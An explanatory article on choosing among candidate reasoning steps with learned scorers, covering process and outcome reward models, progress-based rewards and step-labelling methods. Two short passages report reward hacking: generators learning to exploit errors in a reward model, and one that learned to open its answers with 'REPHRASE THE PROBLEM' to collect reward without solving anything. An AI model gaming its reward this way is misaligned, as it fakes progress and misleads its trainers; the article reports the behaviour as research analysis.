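# Choosing among candidate reasoning steps with learned scorers in language-model agents

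## What a step selector does

A step selector chooses the next step when a language model works through a problem. A language model is a program that continues a text, and developers have it solve long problems by writing out the solution in steps. In mathematics, a step is usually one line of working. In an agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, a step is an action, also called a turn, and the model receives the result of each action before it produces the next. The model could continue in many ways at each point, and an ordinary system takes whichever step the model produces. With a step selector, the model proposes several next steps, a second model gives each one a score, and the system continues from the step with the highest score.

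### The loop

The model that proposes is the *generator*, and the model that gives the numbers is the *scorer*. The scorer, together with the rule that turns its numbers into a choice, makes up the *selector*. As pseudocode:

```
text = the problem
repeat:
    propose   the generator writes N candidate next steps, given text
    score     the scorer gives each candidate a number, given text
    select    keep the candidate with the highest number
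    text = text + the kept candidate
           (an agent also carries out the action and adds the result)
until the kept candidate states a final answer, or the step limit runs out
```

Keeping the top-scored of N candidates is called *best-of-N*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran this loop with N = 96 and a limit of 15 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one of those problems, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the solver must find how many masks he uses in two days. Suppose the generator proposes "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day", "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day" and "3 × 2 = 6 outings in two days". A good scorer might give these 0.95, 0.05 and 0.93. The first and third both lead to the right answer, 12, so it hardly matters which of them the selector keeps,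 as long as it rejects the second.

At each step, the loop keeps one candidate and permanently discards the other 95. Uesato and colleagues used it to produce worked solutions for further training. To answer test questions, they instead generated 96 complete solutions and ranked those, because in early experiments ranking after each step had raised the rate of wrong final answers by 1 to 2%. They did not explain the increase. A plausible reason is that one bad choice by the scorer spoils the only solution being built, whereas with 96 finished solutions the scorer can still pick a different one.

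Much of the literature describes these parts using terms from *reinforcement learning*, a family of training methods in which a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The generator is called the *policy*, and a learned model that supplies the reward is called a *reward model*. Researchers also use "reward model" for scorers that only rank candidates and are never used to train a model. They sometimes call a scorer a "verifier", although it only predicts whether a step is good and can be wrong. A *rollout* is a continuation that the generator samples from a partial solution to the end. If seven of ten rollouts from a partial solution reach the right answer, 0.7 is a rough estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from there.

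### Scoring steps and scoring finished answers

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) judges a finished solution. A *process reward model* (PRM) judges the steps along the way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the difference as one of inputs and outputs. An ORM computes a single number for a whole solution,

r = R(problem, all steps),

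while a PRM computes one for each step i in the light of the steps before it,

r_i = R(problem, steps 1 to i − 1, step i).

Step scores are useful because a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. On the face-mask problem, a model that Uesato and colleagues had trained only on final answers reached the correct answer, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". They measured how often this happens with the *trace error rate*, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step.

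In practice, the two kinds of scorer work more similarly than the formulas suggest. Uesato and colleagues built one of each, and both predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. Only the training labels differ. For the ORM, every step is labeled by whether the whole solution ended in the right answer. For the PRM, each step is labeled by whether human annotators had found a major mistake so far. A system can therefore use an ORM halfway through a solution to estimate whether it will end in the right answer, or combine a PRM's step scores into one score for a finished solution. The terms "process" and "outcome" describe the labels a scorer was trained on, not whether the system uses it to choose single steps or whole answers.

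On school mathematics, it made little difference whether a scorer was trained on final-answer labels (the ORM) or step labels (the PRM). Uesato and colleagues used each scorer to rank the same generator's 96 solutions. The ORM left 14.8% of final answers wrong and the PRM 14.1%. Trace error was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, against 11.4% without any scorer, and the gap between the two scorers was much smaller than the disagreement between human raters. The ORM had in effect learned to check steps, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn against generalising, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The two kinds of label should differ much more in tasks where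 bad conduct can produce a good-looking result.

### Choosing with the scores or training on them

A system can use scores to select among candidates from an unchanged generator, or to train the generator by using them as the reward in reinforcement learning. Selection requires generating and scoring N candidates for every problem. Training takes a lot of computation once, but afterwards the generator can answer in a single attempt.

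Uesato and colleagues tested an ORM both for training a generator and for choosing among its attempts. After ordinary training on worked solutions, the generator got 41.1% of final answers wrong with one attempt per problem. Further training on the ORM's scores reduced that to 31.2%, still with one attempt. Without this further training, using the ORM to choose among 96 attempts reduced the error to 14.8%, and combining both methods reduced it to 12.7%. Selection reduced errors far more than further training did, but most of its gain came from having 96 attempts. Taking the most common final answer among them, with no scorer, already reduced the error to 22.3%, so the scorer contributed the remaining 7.5 points.

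Step scores also seem better suited to choosing than to training. Liu and colleagues conclude from published comparisons that PRMs often beat ORMs in selection and search, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a generator can learn to exploit errors in the scores.

### Why single steps matter

If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a generator has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%. Raising the per-step chance to 98% nearly doubles the probability of completing the task, to 67%.

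For an error rate ε and T steps, the success probability is (1 − ε)^T. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this is exact under the two conditions just given and that it never exceeds e^(−εT). The product εT is the expected number of errors per task. As a rule of thumb, the success rate is about 37% with one expected error and 67% with 0.4. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same relation for the number of steps at which success falls to one half. This is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the reliability per step, or about 14 steps at 95%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%.

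The basic argument for selecting step by step is that errors compound over a long task. A generator that is right on 80% of steps completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time. Suppose it instead proposes two candidates for each step, with independent errors, and a scorer always picks a correct one if there is one. A step then fails only when both candidates are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, and the task succeeds 44% of the time. Both assumptions are optimistic. Two samples from one generator may well share the same misunderstanding of the problem, and a real scorer misjudges some steps, so its errors compound over the task just as the generator's do.

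In practice, errors are not independent, and not all of them are fatal. Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary of words and integers, and had to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers edited the conversation to make more of the earlier answers wrong, the models were less accurate at turn 100. For these models, a wrong step does direct damage and also makes later errors more likely. The second effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

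An error is not always fatal, since a model can notice a slip and repair it, and an agent can often retry a failed command. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a diagnostic study of agents, describes a transition region as tasks get longer, where success collapses and failures shift from recoverable local errors to unrecoverable derailments. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, runs tend to either go well or fail badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers the failures.

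Average reliability per step can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a generator never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 10% of steps on the other half. Its average reliability is 95% per step, yet it finishes 56% of 20-step tasks without error, rather than the 36% expected if every step were 95% reliable. Among the runs still free of errors after 20 steps, the error rate has dropped from 5% to about 1% because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, although no single task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes this point against several recent analyses that used curves of success against task length to conclude that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The curves are also compatible with a failure rate that stays constant or even rises within each task. Running the same task repeatedly can narrow the possibilities.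 Zhao analysed repeated runs in public data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In an older release, the results for five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In a newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. All of these results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

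Raising the gain per step to the power of the number of steps does not give the gain in finished tasks. If errors cluster in hard tasks, the selector has little to improve on easy tasks, and on hard ones all N candidates may be wrong.

### From answer verifiers to agents

Learned selection for mathematical reasoning began with scoring whole solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of problems that take two to eight steps, because even the largest models of the time kept failing on such problems. They argued that a model writing from left to right had no way to correct its own errors, so solutions that went wrong soon became unrecoverable. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a separate verifier to predict the label. At test time,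 the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered in one attempt. Results improved with up to 400 candidates and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the growing risk of finding incorrect solutions that the verifier ranked highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

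A year later, Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback. The two methods did nearly equally well on final answers, which gave no strong reason to pay people to label steps. But in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels on harder mathematics, though they too used the step scores to rank finished solutions.

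Researchers have since applied step selection to agents that work in terminals and browsers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists scorers for web navigation and graphical interfaces alongside those for mathematics and code. The selection loop stays the same, but scoring is harder because it is often unclear until much later whether an action, such as opening a particular page, was a good move. A line of algebra, by contrast, is right or wrong as soon as it is written. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for agents, the correctness of a single action has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Some actions also have effects outside the text. A system can delete a bad line of working, but if an agent has already sent an email or overwritten a file, switching to a better-scored alternative doesn't undo it.

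## Deciding what a step's score should mean

Before training a scorer, developers have to decide what its score should measure. A "good" step could be one that is true, one that is likely to lead to the right answer, one that raises the chance of reaching it, or one that is better than the other candidates. A small counting problem shows how a step can be good in one of these senses but not in another.

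How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3? There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but the 16 multiples of 6 belong to both groups, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Suppose the generator has written down the counts 50 and 33, and proposes three next steps:

- Candidate A subtracts the overlap: "The count is 50 + 33 − 16."
- Candidate B states a true but idle fact: "Every even number ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8."
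- Candidate C reads fluently but counts the multiples of 6 twice: "Combining the two groups, exactly 50 + 33 = 83 integers qualify."

### The four targets

Write s for the problem together with the steps so far, and a for a candidate step. The four targets are:

- **Correctness** is 1 if a is valid given s, and 0 if it is not.
- **Value**, Q(s, a), is the probability that a stated generator reaches a right result after taking step a from s.
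- **Progress**, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the change in that probability. V(s) is the generator's chance of success before anyone chooses the step, which is the average of Q(s, a) over the steps it might write.
- **Preference** is the probability that a is better than another candidate b from the same s. A common formula is σ(R(s, a) − R(s, b)), where R is the scorer's number and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference into a probability.

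With illustrative values for the three candidates, and V(s) = 0.70, the first three targets give:

| Candidate | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: subtracts the overlap | 1 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| B: idle fact | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C: double-counts | 0 | 0.15 | −0.55 |

These numbers are consistent if the generator writes a step like A 55% of the time, one like B 20% and one like C 25%, since 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.70.

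A correctness score rules out candidate C but cannot separate A from B, because both are true. Progress and value both separate them, since only A brings the solution closer. All three candidates start from the same s, so progress subtracts the same 0.70 from each one's value. Progress and value therefore always rank candidates from the same partial solution in the same order. The rankings can differ when a system compares steps from different partial solutions or adds up the scores along a solution.

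A preference scorer would ideally rank A above B and B above C. Liu and colleagues point out that its usual training objective constrains only the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and −1 fit the training data as well as 102, 101 and 99. If all the candidates double-count, the scorer still ranks one of them first, and its score doesn't show that they are all wrong. If it was trained only on comparisons between candidates from the same partial solution, that training also gives no reason to trust its comparisons between candidates from different partial solutions. The meaning of "better" is also left to the people or models that supply the comparisons, who may judge by soundness, by usefulness or by how confident the text sounds.

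### Value depends on the generator

Candidate C has a value of 0.15 rather than zero because the generator sometimes corrects the double-counting by subtracting the 16 afterwards. A generator that is better at repairing errors might succeed 80% of the time after C, 92% after B and 98% after A. C's value would then rise from 0.15 to 0.80, although its text would be the same and its claim would still be false. With the same mix of proposals, V(s) would be about 0.92, so C's progress would rise from −0.55 to −0.12.

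A sound step can also have low value if it begins an elegant method that the generator cannot finish. Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step is not necessarily more likely to lead to a correct answer. A value score therefore has a fixed meaning only once its developers specify which generator continues from the step, and the score can go out of date when they replace that generator.

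Weaknesses in the test for a "right result" also carry over to value. If that test checks only the final answer, solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps count as successes. Lightman and colleagues found that outcome scorers trained on labels from a large process reward model were noticeably better than those trained on labels from checking the final answer. They attribute the difference to solutions with wrong steps but right answers.

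### Measuring progress with another generator

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure progress, and that this progress should be measured using a different generator, the *prover*, from the one being guided. They reject correctness as the target because a generator may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer.

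Their case against using value alone comes from *beam search*, which keeps several partial solutions at once and extends the most promising. Suppose it can keep only one of two partial solutions. The first is the counting solution after candidate B, with a value of 0.70 and no progress. The second began by listing the qualifying integers one by one, which this generator completes correctly 35% of the time. Its latest step switches to counting multiples, which raises the chance to 60%. Ranking by value would keep the first solution, while ranking by progress would keep the second because its latest step improved its chance of success.

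Progress on its own would be a poor guide, since a step that lifts a nearly hopeless solution from 1% to 30% would beat both. Setlur and colleagues therefore add the two:

score = Q_generator(s, a) + α · A_prover(s, a)

In their search experiments, a weight α of 0.5 worked best for two generators and 0.2 for a third. With α = 0.5, and using one generator for both terms to keep the example simple, the idle branch scores 0.70 and the changed method 0.725. Choosing the changed method relies on the rest of the search, because the generator would still succeed more often from the idle branch if it finished alone from here.

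A different prover is useful because the generator's own progress can carry little information. A weak generator fails from nearly everywhere, so its value is close to zero before and after almost any step, and so is its progress. In reinforcement learning, adding the generator's own progress to the final-answer reward gives exactly the same update as the final-answer reward alone. A very strong prover's progress is also close to zero, because it reaches 67 after candidate A, B or C. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a good prover's chances of success differ clearly between the generator's steps, and that a good prover may be weaker than the generator.

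They support this with a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the generator. Up to a constant factor, the improvement is at least the average over states of

Var[A_prover] + E[A_prover · A_generator],

where both terms range over the steps the generator might write. The first term is large when the prover distinguishes those steps. The second becomes negative when the prover favours steps from which the generator does badly. (The last lines of their proof print a minus sign before the second term, but the preceding derivation gives a plus, which is also what their explanation requires.) The bound assumes exact scores for every possible step, and it concerns training, so it does not directly show that a prover improves selection.

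One prover they recommend is the generator itself with K attempts, which succeeds if any attempt is correct. Under this prover, a step's value is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is its value with a single attempt. On a hard problem where two candidate steps have values of 0.10 and 0.05, four attempts raise these to 0.34 and 0.19, which roughly triples the gap. On the counting problem, four attempts raise the values of candidates A and B to 1.00 and 0.99, and the gap almost disappears.

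The formula always rises with Q, so this prover never changes the order of candidates that extend the same partial solution. Setlur and colleagues compute its value from the generator's predicted value, so it adds no new information about a step either. In the simple loop that keeps one candidate at a time, it would pick the same steps as value alone. It can matter only when a search compares different partial solutions or when the scores serve as training rewards. Only a prover that is a different model from the generator can change the order within one partial solution.

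The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the 2-billion model searched with its own multi-attempt provers, four attempts gave better results than two or 32 at every beam size. With separate models as provers, the 9-billion model was the best guide for the 2-billion generator and the 27-billion model for the 9-billion one. But the 27-billion generator did better with the weaker 9-billion prover than with itself as the prover. Setlur and colleagues also report that adding progress to value made beam search eight times as compute-efficient as using value alone. This is good evidence that an intermediate prover can help, though it comes from one family of models and one kind of problem. Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a good prover as the generator changes during training.

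### When maximising step scores leads to right answers

A mathematical result supports progress over value more generally. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that progress under any generator can serve as an optimal step reward, while value can lead to worse than optimal results. For written reasoning, simple addition shows why. Each step's progress is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before, so along a whole solution the intermediate terms cancel:

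total progress = final result (1 or 0) − the prover's chance of success at the start

Every solution to the problem starts with the same chance of success, so the solutions with the highest total progress are exactly the ones that end correctly. This isn't true of total value, because steps that don't help solve the problem can still raise it. For example, three unhelpful facts in a row, each with a value of 0.70, add 2.1 to the total.

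Setlur and colleagues ran into this problem in training when they rewarded a generator with the prover's value instead of its progress. The generator learned to begin its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover usually succeeds after that line, so the line earned a reward. The generator settled into this habit and failed to find solutions that would have earned more.

The proof that progress under any generator is optimal assumes exact scores, under which a difference of 0.001 is enough to choose between two steps. A learned scorer makes errors much larger than that, so in practice the differences have to be big enough to learn. This can explain why Setlur and colleagues found some provers useless.

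The guarantee also covers only the total over a whole solution, not each choice within it. A selector that always takes the step with the most progress under a prover other than the generator can pick a method that the prover would complete but the generator cannot. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general test for rewards of this kind, based on the sum of step rewards from an action onward. Maximising this sum is safe only if every action with the highest sum is also best for the final outcome. If a good action ties with a worse one for the highest sum, the selector may choose the worse one.

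### The condition for improving an agent

A selector does not have to find the best candidate every time to be useful. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, prove a condition for agents that choose among N candidate actions at every turn. The guided agent does at least as well as the unguided generator if

the average of A(s, a) ≥ 0,

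where s ranges over the states that the guided agent visits and a over the actions it takes there. A(s, a) is progress under the unguided generator, so it compares taking the selected action and then continuing unguided with continuing unguided straight away.

The proof uses a standard result called the performance difference lemma. For a task of limited length that ends in success or failure, the lemma gives

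guided success rate − unguided success rate = expected total progress of the chosen actions.

If the selector's choices replace the generator's one turn at a time, each replacement changes the chance of success by the progress of the chosen action, and the total change is the sum of these changes. Bhandari and colleagues state a version that gives later rewards slightly less weight, but the reasoning is the same.

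The condition is weaker than requiring good choices in every state, since gains in some states can offset losses in others. But the average is over the states the guided agent reaches, which depend on the steps selected. A scorer that works well on the generator's ordinary runs may still select poor steps in states that its earlier selections led to.

Bhandari and colleagues also split the average progress into the gain from an oracle selector, which always picks the best candidate, minus the loss from the real selector's mistakes. Selection helps when the gain exceeds the loss. In the counting example with two independent candidates per step, an oracle selector would keep steps with an average value of 0.865, a gain of 0.165 over V(s) = 0.70. Suppose the real selector favors fluent writing, so it keeps a step like C whenever one is present and otherwise chooses at random. Its kept steps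 have an average value of about 0.56, a loss of about 0.30 relative to the oracle. This loss exceeds the gain, so selection does worse than accepting the generator's first proposal.

The theorem does not show that any actual selector meets the condition. Checking it directly would require knowing the generator's true chance of success after each chosen action in the states the guided agent reaches, but the experiments in the same paper report pass rates instead. Because the lemma is an equation, the success rate improves exactly when average progress is positive. The condition explains how selection can help despite mistakes, but it cannot predict a selector's benefit without running the agent or estimating progress separately. It also does not establish whether the improvement will carry over to other tasks or is worth generating N candidates.

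### Matching the target to the use

Correctness is the right target for finding errors, because the scorer should mark candidate C as wrong even if the generator usually recovers from it. A value score could be high for C if the generator is strong, or low for a sound step that a weak generator finds hard to continue. A scorer can also learn both targets. Liu and colleagues describe two systems, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that have separate outputs for whether a step is correct and how likely it is to lead to a right answer.

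If scores were exact, value, progress and a preference based on either would all pick the same next step from a single partial solution. The choice among them can therefore depend on which one a model learns most reliably. A search that compares different partial solutions needs scores on a common scale, which makes value the natural base. The results of Setlur and colleagues are a reason to add progress to value.

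Correctness is hardest to apply to exploratory actions. Opening an error log is neither true nor false, and it repairs nothing. If the agent would succeed 50% of the time from its current position and 80% after reading the log, the progress from reading it is +0.30. That gain depends on the generator using what it reads, so a useful action can appear pointless when the generator is weak. The score also has to average over what the log might contain, because opening it may have been the best action available even if it reveals that the task is nearly hopeless and so lowers the chance of success.

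## Getting labels for steps

A scorer learns to judge steps from labeled examples. A final answer is easy to label because a program can compare it with the known answer, but steps have no answer key. Developers have paid people to label steps, estimated labels from rollouts, prompted another language model to judge the steps, compared them with a worked solution, and checked them with formal proof tools. Each method produces its own kind of error, which a scorer trained on the labels can learn.

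### Human annotation

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released with their 2023 study. It contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. A generator built on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Annotators marked a step as positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion. They might have marked Candidate B's remark about even numbers in the counting problem as neutral.

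Annotators labeled each solution only up to its first mistake, so the dataset has no labels for the steps after it. Labeling this way took about as much work as judging whole solutions, because without a final answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct takes the same work as finding its first mistake.

Because a scorer learns little from obvious errors, Lightman and colleagues chose to label solutions that their current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. Measuring the benefit of this choice with human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large PRM to label training data for smaller scorers. From this, they estimated that labeling convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random ones. They also tried retraining the scorer used to select solutions between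 rounds, but the process was unstable and brought no gain.

The PRM trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 candidate solutions per question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. But the PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, and the ORM on about ten times as many. A fairer test trained small scorers on identical solutions, again with the large PRM as annotator. Scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

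Human labels are expensive because annotators need to follow the mathematics, and they can still disagree about borderline steps. Mistakes are also rare in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports that 129 of the 1,152 steps (11.2%) in a sample from PRM800K's test split were marked as errors. A scorer that called every step correct would match almost 89% of those labels, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a scorer can find mistakes.

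### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. Starting from a given step, a model called the *completer* writes K continuations, and a program checks their final answers. If M of the K reach the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = M/K

hard label = 1 if M ≥ 1, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates the step's value under the completer. The hard label treats a step as correct if any of K rollouts succeeds, so a step with value Q receives a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. That probability is the step's value under a generator that gets K attempts, so neither label directly measures whether the step is correct.

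Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their scorers on hard labels, which fit a standard language-model training pipeline. When LLaMA2-70B generated 256 solutions per MATH problem, the scorer's top-ranked solution was correct for 44.5% of problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for a majority vote. The gain was much smaller with DeepSeek-67B as the generator, where the scorer reached 47.0%, the ORM 45.3% and the majority vote 45.4%.

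Hard labels can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a step is sound but the problem is difficult, so the completer succeeds from it only 10% of the time. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9^8 = 43%, in which case the sound step is labeled wrong. Now suppose a step is flawed, like the double-counting in candidate C, but the completer repairs the flaw and reaches the right answer 20% of the time. At least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^8 = 83%, in which case the flawed step is labeled correct.

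Running more rollouts makes the sound step less likely to be labeled wrong, but it also makes the flawed step more likely to be labeled correct. With 32 rollouts, the probabilities of these errors are 3% and more than 99.9%. A stricter rule that requires two successes out of eight has the opposite effect. It lowers the error rate on the flawed step from 83% to 50% and raises the rate on the sound step from 43% to 81%. More rollouts would measure each step's chance of success more precisely, but no cutoff can reliably accept the sound step and reject the flawed one, because rollouts from the flawed step succeed more often.

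In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that rollout labels differed substantially from human labels, regardless of how capable the completer was or how many rollouts it wrote. The choice of completer also changes the labels. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labeled the same 1,000 solutions with two completers, one built on Qwen2.5-7B and one on Llama-3.1-8B. The two gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps and agreed less on longer solutions.

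### Finding the first mistake by binary search

Running eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts for one training example. If only the first mistake matters, a binary search can find it with fewer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in OmegaPRM, the method described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*.

Take a 16-step solution that ends in a wrong answer and whose first mistake is at step 11. The search proceeds as follows:

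1. Roll out from step 8. Some rollouts succeed, so the mistake must come later.
2. Roll out from step 12. All fail, so the mistake is in steps 9 to 12.
3. Roll out from step 10. Some succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. Roll out from step 11. All fail, so step 11 is the first mistake.

With eight rollouts per tested step, binary search uses 32 rollouts, whereas testing all 16 steps uses 128. Binary search has less of an advantage over a scan that starts at step 1 and stops at the first failure. If the mistake is equally likely to be at any step, the scan tests about eight steps on average and binary search tests four. The scan is faster if the mistake is at step 2, because it tests only two steps.

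Starting the search at a better position can further reduce the number of tests. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework*, located the first mistake in each of 22,000 wrong solutions and found that its position correlated strongly with the problem's difficulty. They therefore choose the starting position based on difficulty. In their example, this finds a mistake at step 3 in two tests instead of three.

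The search relies on rollouts succeeding from every step before the first mistake and failing from every step after it. Chance can break this pattern. If all eight rollouts from a sound step 8 happen to fail, the search continues in steps 1 to 8 and never tests step 11. A mistake that rollouts can repair pushes the search towards a later step instead. The pattern also breaks when a later step corrects an earlier mistake. If step 5 double-counts, step 7 subtracts the overlap and step 11 contains an unrelated mistake, rollouts from step 8 can succeed, and the search then finds step 11 and misses the mistake at step 5.

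The labels still produced useful scorers for choosing final answers. Luo and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and weighted each solution's vote by its score. On 500 MATH problems, this raised accuracy from 67.2% with an unweighted vote to 69.4% for Gemini Pro, and from 54.7% to 58.2% for Gemma 2 27B. Scorers trained on PRM800K or on Math-Shepherd's labels did less well in the same test. OmegaPRM organises its rollouts in a search tree, but Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *SCAN* that tree search is hard to run in parallel because each action depends on the state of the tree. They preferred independent rollouts, which they found comparable in quality and much more efficient.

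### Judges, reference solutions and formal tools

A developer can also prompt a language model to read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. This assesses correctness directly and needs no rollouts, but the model's ability to judge the steps limits the labels' accuracy. Yang and colleagues had people with university degrees check labels from three 2024 models. The checkers accepted a label only if both the verdict and the stated reason were reasonable. They accepted 66.8% of GPT-4o's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96.3% of o1's. Because they read the model's reason before deciding, a persuasive but mistaken explanation could have misled some of them.

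A worked reference solution makes the judge's task easier. In a method called SPARE, the model matches each step with the corresponding part of the reference instead of checking it from scratch. The typical risk is that the model marks a sound step as wrong because it follows a different route. In the counting problem, a reference might compute 50 + 33 − 16. A solution that adds the 17 odd multiples of 3 to the 50 even numbers is just as valid, but "50 + 17" doesn't appear in the reference. The method also needs full worked solutions, while rollouts need only final answers.

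Formal tools replace judgement with a mechanical check. The proof assistant Lean, for example, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. FoVer, a recent method by Kamoi and colleagues, trains step verifiers with formal tools instead of human annotation, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean as the basis for labelling proofs written in ordinary language. Rollouts are a poor fit for such proofs because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key.

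When a step is written in ordinary language, translating it for a formal tool can introduce errors. Candidate C contains the sum 50 + 33 = 83, which is true. A translation that captures only the arithmetic would pass, and the flawed step would be labeled correct. To expose the error, the translation must state the step's full claim, that exactly 83 integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, which a formal tool can then refute. Conversely, if the translation leaves out an assumption, the tool may be unable to confirm a sound step.

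### Comparing rollouts, judges and people

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the same 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on labels from different sources. It tests each one on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the scorer locates the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a solution with no mistakes, so a scorer that accepts everything gets zero.

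The table shows the average F1 over the four parts of ProcessBench and the two rates used to compute F1 on its OlympiadBench part, which contains hard competition problems. It also shows the accuracy on seven other test sets when the scorer chose among eight finished solutions.

| Labels | Solutions labeled | Average F1 | First mistakes located (OlympiadBench) | Sound solutions accepted (OlympiadBench) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
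|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on rollout labels rejected more than half of the sound solutions to hard problems. This is expected from the 0.9^8 calculation, since completers often fail on such problems even from sound steps. On the easy problems of GSM8K, it had the best F1 of the three scorers. The scorer trained on the judge's labels accepted almost every sound solution but missed three quarters of the mistakes.

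The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because both labeled the same solutions. PRM800K also differs in who wrote its solutions and how Lightman and colleagues chose them, so its lead may not come entirely from the human labels. The sources rank in the opposite order on accuracy, shown in the last column, and all three scorers did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Choosing a right answer doesn't require finding the mistakes in a solution, so different labels do better on this test.

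Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of successful rollouts needed to call a step correct, and results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. Accepting a step after a single success worked best, despite its 83% error rate in the example above. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after the researchers removed the noisiest examples. They argue that soft labels blur the difference between right and wrong by giving many sound steps a score below 1, and that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate. If a step's true value is 0.5, the estimate M/8 has a standard error of about 0.18. Soft labels would still be the natural choice for a scorer meant to predict value.

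To remove noise, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A scorer trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all 860,000 with the judge's labels. They then filtered a set of three million examples down to 1.5 million to train their final 7-billion-parameter scorer, which reached an F1 of 73.5.

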